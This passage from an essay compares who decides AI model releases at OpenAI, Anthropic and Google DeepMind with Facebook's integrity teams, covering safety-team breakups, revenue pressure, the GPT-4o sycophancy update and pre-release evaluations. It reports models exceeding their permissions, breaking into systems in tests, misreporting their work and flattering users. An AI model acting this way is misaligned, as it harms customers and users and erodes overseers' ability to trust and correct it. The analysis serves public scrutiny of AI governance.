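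4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. It has the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns, Jay Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024.

No safety employee can veto a release. The advisory group approves the company's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to a disaster, so it has a firm say in what OpenAI tests for, but it can only make recommendations about releases. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, made the chief executive, or someone he designated, the default decision-maker. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release therefore has to convince the advisory group, which has to convince the executives or, if they refuse, the committee.

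On paper, this is still a better position than Facebook's integrity staff had. They usually wanted to change a product that billions of people were already using, so if nobody made a decision, the harmful version stayed in place. A new model is not yet on sale, and the framework requires someone to show that its safeguards are adequate before release. The advantage shrinks once a lab has announced a release date and disappears once customers have the model.

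OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It restates the rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce them. The California law allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking a published framework. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, but a researcher can now tell her managers that ignoring the framework would be illegal. She would find it harder to insist that a model had crossed a risk threshold, because OpenAI decides that itself, partly through what the document calls "a holistic judgment" of the evidence.

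### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has come closer to giving someone in charge of safety a veto. Under the 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether the model could go ahead, so a firm refusal by either should have been enough to hold it back. But the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. He had far more standing than Chakrabarti or Stepanov, and more reason to want the company to succeed commercially.

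Above them is the board, and above the board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic described the trust in 2023 as a group of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would choose a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. The trustees do not approve models, but if they thought a release was reckless, they could choose directors who would oppose or replace the chief executive. That might take months, while a release decision may take weeks. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

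Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", staff write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The framework does not specify who makes the final decision. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority of the votes. This makes it the lab most like Facebook in ownership, although neither founder is chief executive. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused.

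| Company | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, to 2020 | Integrity teams | Rosen and other executives | Zuckerberg, on anything he took up | Nobody |
| OpenAI | Safety staff | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic, 2024 policy | Safety staff | Safety staff, after comments from other experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board |
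| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | Those who write the safety case | Internal governance bodies | Google's management |

### What November 2023 showed about boards

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal powers of any of these bodies. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it can order a halt to a release, and it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, as the company's nonprofit parent became known in the October 2025 restructuring. The foundation kept only about a quarter of the company's shares, but it appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety questions, the directors have to consider the company's mission and not shareholders' interests. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

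The nonprofit's board also had clear legal authority when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered them jobs. The directors couldn't run the company without its staff. Three of the directors who had voted to remove Altman lost their seats. Kokotajlo, who thought all three had been focused on safety, told Goldman that their removal "sort of sealed the deal". He said Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, seemed to have been consolidating power since, but added that he'd had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

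That episode was about the chief executive's job, not a model. Employees who would resign to bring back their leader might accept a two-month delay to a product. So November 2023 probably makes the committee look weaker than it would be in a dispute over one release. But a board can't stop a release it doesn't know about. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The committee's right to safety briefings before major releases addresses this, as long as the briefings are frank.

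There is no public record of the committee overruling OpenAI's executives, or of Anthropic's trustees forcing a change to a release. Management may have been careful enough to avoid a confrontation, or the overseers may be avoiding one themselves. Facebook's board would have had no record of overruling management either, because Zuckerberg controlled it.

### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

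Anthropic once had the industry's clearest promise to stop developing a model if it could not make it safe enough under its policy. It removed that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The usual argument for such a condition is that a careful lab that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead, so it loses influence without making anyone safer. This applies the theory of inside influence to a whole company. The argument may be correct, but Anthropic rarely gets far ahead of its competitors, and the condition makes the promise weakest when competition is strongest, which is also when staff would most need it.

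The change took away the best text a safety researcher could have cited in a later argument. No published document shows a researcher asking to keep the pledge and being refused, so there is no public record of Anthropic overruling its staff on this, and some of them may have thought the pledge was unrealistic. Earlier versions of the policy let the board approve changes after consulting the trust, so Anthropic needed no permission from outside its own governance. Anthropic rewrote its rule openly and in general terms, which is more respectable than Zuckerberg's exception for one man, Alex Jones, but in both cases the people the rule was meant to bind were able to change it.

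### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI provides stronger evidence in the other direction. In July 2026, during a test, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By August the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for tightening the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that some of the training it stopped was for Astra and its successors.

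The 2025 framework said that if a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some of the work before it was sure that Astra had reached that level.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI released Astra that month with its most powerful cyber tools restricted. The pause seems to have given OpenAI time to make real improvements, including training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and adding monitoring that can interrupt unauthorised activity. But OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, against a standard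 it had not finished writing when the model arrived.

In late September, OpenAI also temporarily halted training of its top models on tasks that use external tools. Then, on 28 September, it confirmed that it had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update meant for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users accurately what it had done. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

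The same training that caused the trouble may have made the product better. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from being lazy, or giving up when a task gets difficult. Suppose a user asks a model to fix a program, but the model lacks the password to a database. A lazy model stops there, while an overeager one looks for another way in. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors, which customers would have liked.

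No public account identifies who decided to shelve the model. Jain ran the department responsible for safety and explained the result to the press, so staff findings clearly mattered. Under OpenAI's procedure, the advisory group would have made a recommendation and the executives would have accepted it, but nobody has described either step. The executives may not have been obliged to accept the recommendation. The 2025 framework's thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement. It lists a model's tendency to undermine safeguards only as a subject for research, and the 2026 legal framework calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". Unless the rewritten rules had filled this gap, OpenAI shelved the model at its own discretion. That is an encouraging sign about its executives in September 2026, but it would be less help to a researcher under different executives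 or in a worse financial year.

OpenAI was under intense outside pressure, though not all of it favoured caution. That month Altman had backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for slower development, and a few days before the announcement OpenAI had disclosed more cases of its models reaching places they shouldn't. Releasing a model known to be more deceptive would have been very awkward. But President Trump was dismissing fears of AI as a "hoax" and was due to meet executives from the leading companies the day after the announcement. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, Jasper Jackson (2026) expected some people to call the decision a publicity stunt. He doubted it was one, because many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He also thought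 dropping a model just before its annual developer conference would hurt OpenAI, and noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

OpenAI lost some time but kept most of its investment, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and the company planned to build later versions on the same base model. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. So OpenAI had either raised its standard for release since releasing that model or missed something in testing.

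Most likely, staff found the problem, executives chose to act on it, and months of bad publicity made that choice easier. Facebook accepted its broadest changes to the feed when it feared violence around an election, and dropped many of them once the danger seemed to have passed. OpenAI's decision came during a comparable emergency, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do in ordinary times. A dated recommendation from the advisory group would show much more clearly how much the staff's advice counted. A second refusal of this kind, after the press had lost interest, would be even better evidence.

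Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but thinks no private company should make this decision, since it loses money by being careful and its rivals may not follow. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies can release them. Safety staff's findings would then go to someone who is not responsible for the company's revenue, much as the firewall proposed at Facebook would have kept political staff away from ranking.

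### When a company breaks up a safety team

An organisation chart can also change. Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity in December 2020, and OpenAI has dissolved several safety teams since 2024.

| Team | Date | Company's account | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic Integrity, Facebook | December 2020 | Share the group's experience across the company | Moved to other teams under Rosen |
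| Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | Integrate the work more deeply into research | Both leaders resigned, and some staff continued similar work elsewhere |
| AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Move its members and projects to other teams | Miles Brundage, who led it, left to publish more freely |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | February 2026 | A routine reorganisation | Its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", and the others changed teams |

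The four teams did different work. Superalignment did technical research, while AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI that could do most human work. Mission Alignment, a group of about half a dozen people, mostly explained the company's purpose to its own employees and the public. Losing that team would affect a release decision less than losing the people who test models.

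A fifth case would matter more than the other four. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. This source is an AI-generated summary of press coverage on an incident-tracking site, so it is weak evidence about the details.

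The companies' explanation is plausible in principle. Other teams can come to hand their safety problems to a central team, while a specialist who works alongside product engineers can catch mistakes early. Facebook denied to VICE News that it had disbanded Civic Integrity. Alex Heath of The Information, who saw the internal memos, reported that roughly 300 people were joining a larger organisation, Central Integrity, so their jobs continued. But former employees said that management had "grown weary of the team's criticisms", according to Nieman Lab. Poor performance is an unlikely reason for the reorganisation, because TIME reported that both Facebook and former staff said the team had been effective.

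Under either account, a reorganisation chart would show the same people in new teams, so the chart can't settle which is right. Retention is a better test, because if dispersal spreads expertise, most of the specialists should still be at the company a year later and working on safety. Kokotajlo counted about 30 people at OpenAI working on the long-term risks of very capable AI, and said that only about 16 were left by August 2024. This is one critic's count, and some of those who left resigned before OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, so the break-up can't have caused all the departures. It would also help to compare the figure with turnover among OpenAI's other researchers, since competitors were trying to hire them too.

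Another test is whether the team's unfinished projects kept their computing power, its proposals still reached executives, and somebody with the former leader's rank still argued for them. Facebook's record on this is mixed. The company withdrew many of Civic Integrity's emergency measures in the same weeks that it dispersed the team, and switched off three of them by mistake. Such mistakes can happen when the people who built a system have just changed jobs. Yet in 2021 it made the limits on recommending political groups permanent, without a separate civic team to press for them. Heath reported that Chakrabarti was expected to look for a new role when he came back from leave, so the staff lost the leader who had taken their disputes to Rosen.

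The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for OpenAI's account. If OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team by mid-August, staff elsewhere in the company still found a serious fault six weeks later, and executives acted on it. However, Jain's safety systems department had not been dissolved, and it may have been doing that kind of testing all along. Internal records of what Preparedness staff recommended in their last months as a team, and of how often executives accepted similar advice afterwards, would be much better evidence than the company's announcements or the complaints of people who left.

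## What a safety objection is weighed against

Facebook took in about $86 billion in 2020, almost all from advertisers. A test of a few weeks could rarely measure how a News Feed change would eventually affect revenue, so Facebook used visits, comments and reshares as proxies. Some managers may have believed that one such proxy, the meaningful social interactions metric (MSI), measured what users wanted.

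An integrity team therefore had to weigh an exact loss against a vague gain. If demoting some type of post reduced visits by half a per cent, and revenue fell in proportion, Facebook would lose about $430 million a year. In return, fewer people might believe a rumour, or there might be less hatred in a country where Facebook sold few ads. Nobody could put a dollar value on that after a month's test, and many of the people who benefited would not be in the test or even on Facebook. The company itself might gain if fewer users left in disgust, but perhaps only years later, and teams were judged on a few months' results.

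A manager can reject a proposal on these terms without being greedy. She can see the loss on a chart and her superiors will ask her about it, while the people the proposal might have protected will never know she rejected it.

### The limit on losses from scam advertising

Meta's staff could measure the cost of acting against fraudulent advertisers directly in revenue, because every advertiser they blocked had been paying Meta. Horwitz reported for Reuters on 6 November 2025, in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, on an internal document from that February. According to the document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions in the first half of 2025 that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue. Meta's revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million, or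 roughly what the company took in every six and a half hours.

The manager in charge noted that this allowance had to cover legitimate ads blocked by mistake as well as scams. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", according to another document. Even if the team had blocked no legitimate ads, it could have removed less than 4 per cent of that income before using up the allowance.

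Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager had written "We have specific revenue guardrails". That sounds like more than a forecast, though staff may have been able to exceed the figure with permission. Fortune (2025) reported that when enforcement staff proposed closing fraudulent accounts, Meta wanted assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact".

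Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. In 2024 it began charging more to advertisers who looked suspicious but fell below that threshold. This made scams less profitable, and the higher prices offset some of the revenue Meta lost by showing fewer scam ads. Stone said tests had found fewer reports of scams and a slight fall in revenue. A company that dislikes losses can easily accept a measure like this, but it still earns money from advertisers it suspects of fraud.

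A second Reuters investigation, by Horwitz and Engen Tham, covered a more expensive measure. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19 per cent to 9 per cent. According to a document from late that year, the team was then "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

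Concern about revenue sometimes helped the safety staff. In 2022 Meta told them to focus on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands, because these scams might upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce engagement and revenue. A pensioner who had lost her savings to someone posing as a soldier could not put the same pressure on Meta as a brand that could advertise elsewhere.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

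In April 2025, OpenAI made a decision much like Facebook's when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model's answers in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, weakened the main signal that had kept the model from flattering people.

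The company then reviewed the new version in several ways:

1. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
2. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.
3. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.
4. Expert testers talked to the model to judge its manner, and some said it "felt" slightly off.

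OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update on 24 and 25 April, and later called this "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gave a fuller account for the New York Times after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the new version, which staff called HH. The hands-on testers belonged to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the team discussed the problem without putting it in a formal report. If so, OpenAI's account is accurate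 but makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

At OpenAI, as at Facebook, the people who wanted to release the change had numbers to support it. Facebook's staff had often measured the harm too, but executives turned them down because of the remedy's drawbacks. At OpenAI nobody had measured the harm, so the people with doubts had no numbers, and executives could believe that they were giving users a better product. A test for sycophancy might have changed the decision, and it was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

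OpenAI also corrected itself much faster. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release, whereas Facebook took almost three years to remove the angry face's extra points. Anyone who typed a question could see ChatGPT's flattery, and users complained immediately that it was telling them they were geniuses. It told one user who proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Facebook's users, by contrast, couldn't see how the company ranked their feeds.

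The correction was incomplete, though. OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, although Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused the crisis, and some began before the April update.

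### What OpenAI changed, and the return of the daily-user target

In 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It would do so based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In line with this promise, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model exceeded its permissions and misreported its work. Facebook is not known to have made a comparable promise to its integrity staff.

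GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists and the child-safety group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

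OpenAI may have kept its safeguards while pursuing that goal. It let customers choose a friendlier personality, and Altman said it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Still, anyone at OpenAI who proposed making the chatbot more reserved that autumn would have had to explain how the change would affect a metric for which the company had set a target. ChatGPT did not yet carry ads, and OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But gamblers also keep returning, so return visits alone don't show that a product helps its users.

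### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) had set out the rules. OpenAI would label ads clearly, keep them separate from answers, and not let them influence those answers. It would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. It would not show ads to anyone it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

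Under the last rule, a company could still ignore the length of each visit while trying hard to increase the number of visits, as the Code Orange target would have required. Facebook also gave up time on the site in 2018 and spent the following years protecting MSI. A promise not to let advertising staff influence the chatbot's personality, or not to judge new models by daily returns, would address Hitzig's worry about incentives more directly.

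By October 2026 the evidence on the other rules was mixed. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reported that ads ran in 89 countries but still appeared only on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI said that it used different models and code to choose ads than to write answers, and that the choice of ad did not affect the answer. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* called this somewhat reassuring but noted that it was OpenAI's own description, not independent evidence.

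The ad labels in ChatGPT had become less prominent. According to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*, ads first appeared in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, while the latest format had no box and a small label off to the side. A spokesperson said that "people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad". The label is still there, so OpenAI hasn't broken its rule, but within eight months it has moved in the direction critics predicted. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust. Those measures are useful if they can detect a slow change, but people may not lose trust over a label they haven't noticed.

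Advertising brings in little of OpenAI's revenue so far, so an executive who refused a safety change to protect ad sales would be protecting a small part of the business. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced at the end of August that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The Business Times had reported that month that the company's total revenue was running above $40 billion a year, so ads supplied at most about 2.5 per cent of it, compared with nearly all of Facebook's.

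That could change. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that the vast majority of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users are on plans that carry ads. AdExchanger reports that OpenAI originally predicted $2.4 billion in ad revenue for 2026. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* quotes Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI vice president, as saying the company would protect consumers' trust even at the expense of revenue. The article compares this to Facebook's early privacy pledges and suggests judging OpenAI by what it does when the revenue target gets harder to reach. OpenAI will be under closer supervision than Facebook was, because in August the European Union put ChatGPT under its Digital Services Act, which requires OpenAI to identify and reduce risks to users' mental wellbeing.

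### Revenue from subscriptions and businesses

OpenAI gets most of its revenue from consumer subscriptions, business products and developers who pay by usage. Anthropic has no ads and mocked OpenAI's in a Super Bowl commercial. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, reports that it made $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone.

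These customers reward different things from advertisers. Someone on a flat monthly plan pays the same whether she sends ten messages or a thousand, and each message uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for. OpenAI needs her to find the subscription worth renewing, but it has no reason to prolong her conversations. A business that pays by usage does generate more revenue for OpenAI when it uses more, but it is buying finished work and can check its quality. If a coding model deletes the business's database, or lists tests it never ran as completed, the business can move to a competitor.

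Anthropic's recent results suggest that customers respond to the quality of a model. Its revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, which thezvi considers slow for Anthropic. He attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. He is inferring the cause, and he is writing about how well the models worked in practice, not safety. But when a safety fault also makes the product worse, a researcher who finds it is also helping the company sell the product.

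Customers can also want a less safe product, and many would probably have liked GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence. A customer can easily notice that a model has stopped halfway through a task, but she may not find out for months that it did something she had not authorised.

### The release race and the shortage of computing power

Facebook was unlikely to lose users to a competitor by delaying a ranking change for a month. Developers who pay for AI models can switch in an afternoon, so a lab that holds back its best model can lose business to a rival that doesn't. When safety staff ask for more time, the cost in lost revenue is therefore obvious, but nobody can measure it with an A/B test. Executives have to forecast how many customers would leave, and a nervous executive can inflate the forecast.

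Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could arrive so quickly that it may not have time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The business plan in the prospectus makes this more likely. On thezvi's reading, the core of that plan is to have Anthropic's models help build their successors, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A safety researcher who wanted to delay that work would be objecting to the business plan itself, whereas Facebook's staff usually objected to one feature of the feed.

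Anthropic is in some ways well placed to accept a delay. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and thezvi says the founders will share a special vote worth 50.1 per cent on ordinary matters, so other shareholders could not easily force them to hurry. But the company has also agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by his count. One supplier, SpaceXAI, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, and Anthropic would owe that money whether or not its next model was ready to sell.

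Much of the safety staff's research involves training and testing large models, so they also need the same chips that the company could use to build its next product or serve customers. The Reuters documents show a similar conflict at Meta, which in 2023 was devoting so much to virtual reality and AI that it ordered its safety staff to restrict their use of its computers and merely "keep the lights on".

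OpenAI had tried to settle the matter in advance. When it announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the team's work over four years. Most safety teams don't get a public commitment with a number in it. But because the promise covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured, it would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled that each year, it would have 800 by 2026, and the promised 20 units would have fallen from 20 per cent of the total to 2.5 per cent.

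The team apparently didn't get even the smaller amount. In May 2024 Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that it had never come close to receiving the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These sources were anonymous and had reason to be disappointed. But Jan Leike, who led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had published no schedule or accounts that would let outsiders check its progress.

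A refusal like this is easy to miss because an executive can make it without rejecting a finding or disputing that a model is dangerous. If he gives the chips to a team with a product to launch, the safety researchers will have fewer findings to report the next year.

### Which harms revenue helps to reduce

Whether a lab's revenue supports safety work depends largely on who suffers the harm, and whether that person can take her money elsewhere.

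| Harm | Who suffers | What safety work may cost | Effect of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, false reports of finished work, exceeding permissions | The customer | Some of the model's persistence | Mostly supports safety work |
| Flattery and emotional dependence | A user who may enjoy it | Returning users | Opposes it until complaints or lawsuits mount |
| Misleading ads | Users on cheap or free plans | Advertising revenue | Opposes it, more strongly as ads grow |
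| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Mostly people who aren't customers | Blocked legitimate requests and delayed releases | Mostly opposes it |
| Loss of control over more capable models | Potentially everyone | Computing power and time | Mostly opposes it |

The row on weapons and cyberattacks is the least obvious, since a bank that buys a lab's model doesn't want criminals to use it to break into banks. But the bank can't protect itself by switching to another supplier, because criminals can keep using the first lab's model. Meanwhile, legitimate biologists and security researchers will complain whenever a filter blocks their work, and the lab can count those complaints but not the attacks the filter prevented. Lawsuits and new laws can correct some of this, and OpenAI accepted a drawback of this kind when it restricted Astra's most powerful cyber tools.

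A researcher who makes models more reliable therefore has commercial support that Facebook's integrity staff rarely had. But a researcher who wants to delay a model that customers are waiting for is closer to the position of Anna Stepanov, who was told in 2020 that her proposal must not materially reduce "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a Facebook engagement metric.

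## Whether staff can show harm before release

Facebook's live tests could often show how much good a change to the feed would do. Safety staff at an AI lab can't run such tests for harms like terrorism, so they have to argue from tests they run before release, and people disagree about what those predict.

### Live tests and pre-release evaluations

Live tests can detect small effects because they include so many people. Suppose 5 per cent of users see a hoax in a given week, and a ranking change cuts this to 4.9 per cent. With 1,000 users in each group, chance would typically produce a difference of about one percentage point, so nobody could detect the improvement. With a million in each group, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.03 points, so a drop of 0.1 points is very unlikely to be luck. On a network of 3 billion people, that drop would mean 3 million fewer people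 seeing the hoax each week.

Analysts call such an estimate an effect size. It applies to the people in the test, the weeks the test ran and the things the company measured. Facebook could survey users and count views of posts that fact-checkers had debunked, but it couldn't count the riots a change prevented.

AI labs run live tests too, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but only for harms mild enough to risk on customers. For more serious harms, they rely on evaluations before release. Some of these measure capability, such as whether a model can find a flaw in software. To forecast harm from a high score, staff have to assume that the test resembles a real attack, that some criminal would use the model for one, that he could complete the remaining steps, and that the safeguards would fail. An executive who accepts the score can still dispute any of these assumptions.

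Other evaluations measure propensity, meaning how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as lying about its work. If a model behaves well in all 3,000 of a set of independent tests, that gives 95 per cent confidence only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks. If customers gave it 10 million tasks a day, it could still fail up to about 10,000 times a day.

### Whether weaker evidence is easier to overrule

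Facebook's integrity staff lost arguments even when they had measured effects to show, often because the same tests also showed a loss of visits or comments. AI safety staff therefore won't necessarily lose more arguments than Facebook's staff did, even though an executive can dismiss a forecast as speculation.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits the expectation better, since colleagues with good A/B results overruled testers who had only a vague unease. Yet measuring the problem might not have stopped the release. OpenAI later wrote that it already had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block launches. By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, although no customer had used it. Much else had changed at OpenAI by then, so the two cases can't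 show why the outcomes differed. They do suggest that weak evidence is most easily overruled when those who favor release have numbers and nobody has agreed what should happen after a bad result.

AI staff may instead be harder to overrule, mainly because their companies have set thresholds in advance. The severity of the harms they forecast doesn't help much without a threshold. Suppose a delay would cost $200 million, and a researcher thinks the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the lab should wait. If her manager thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10 million and the lab should go ahead. No test can settle which of them is right. With a threshold they don't need to settle it, because they have agreed beforehand on a test result that requires safeguards. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra before it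 was sure the model had reached the Critical level, which is good evidence that thresholds can work.

But somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on safety tests released with the model, treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). One reason is that it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in an earlier model. That judgement may be sound, but it doesn't give a dissenting employee a number to cite.

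In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi called such assessments "a function of vibes" in marginal cases, though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. In one biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but graders had never given a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic that this fell short of CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have reached it.

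Thezvi disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold for AI research. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic had reported no sign that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, then estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. The estimate concerned a different internal model, but thezvi considered that model close in ability to Mythos 5.2. He argued that Anthropic could not confidently say Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. A researcher who wanted to hold the model back could have cited METR's estimate, but Anthropic would still have decided whether to release it.

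### The thin charges of the 2024 letter

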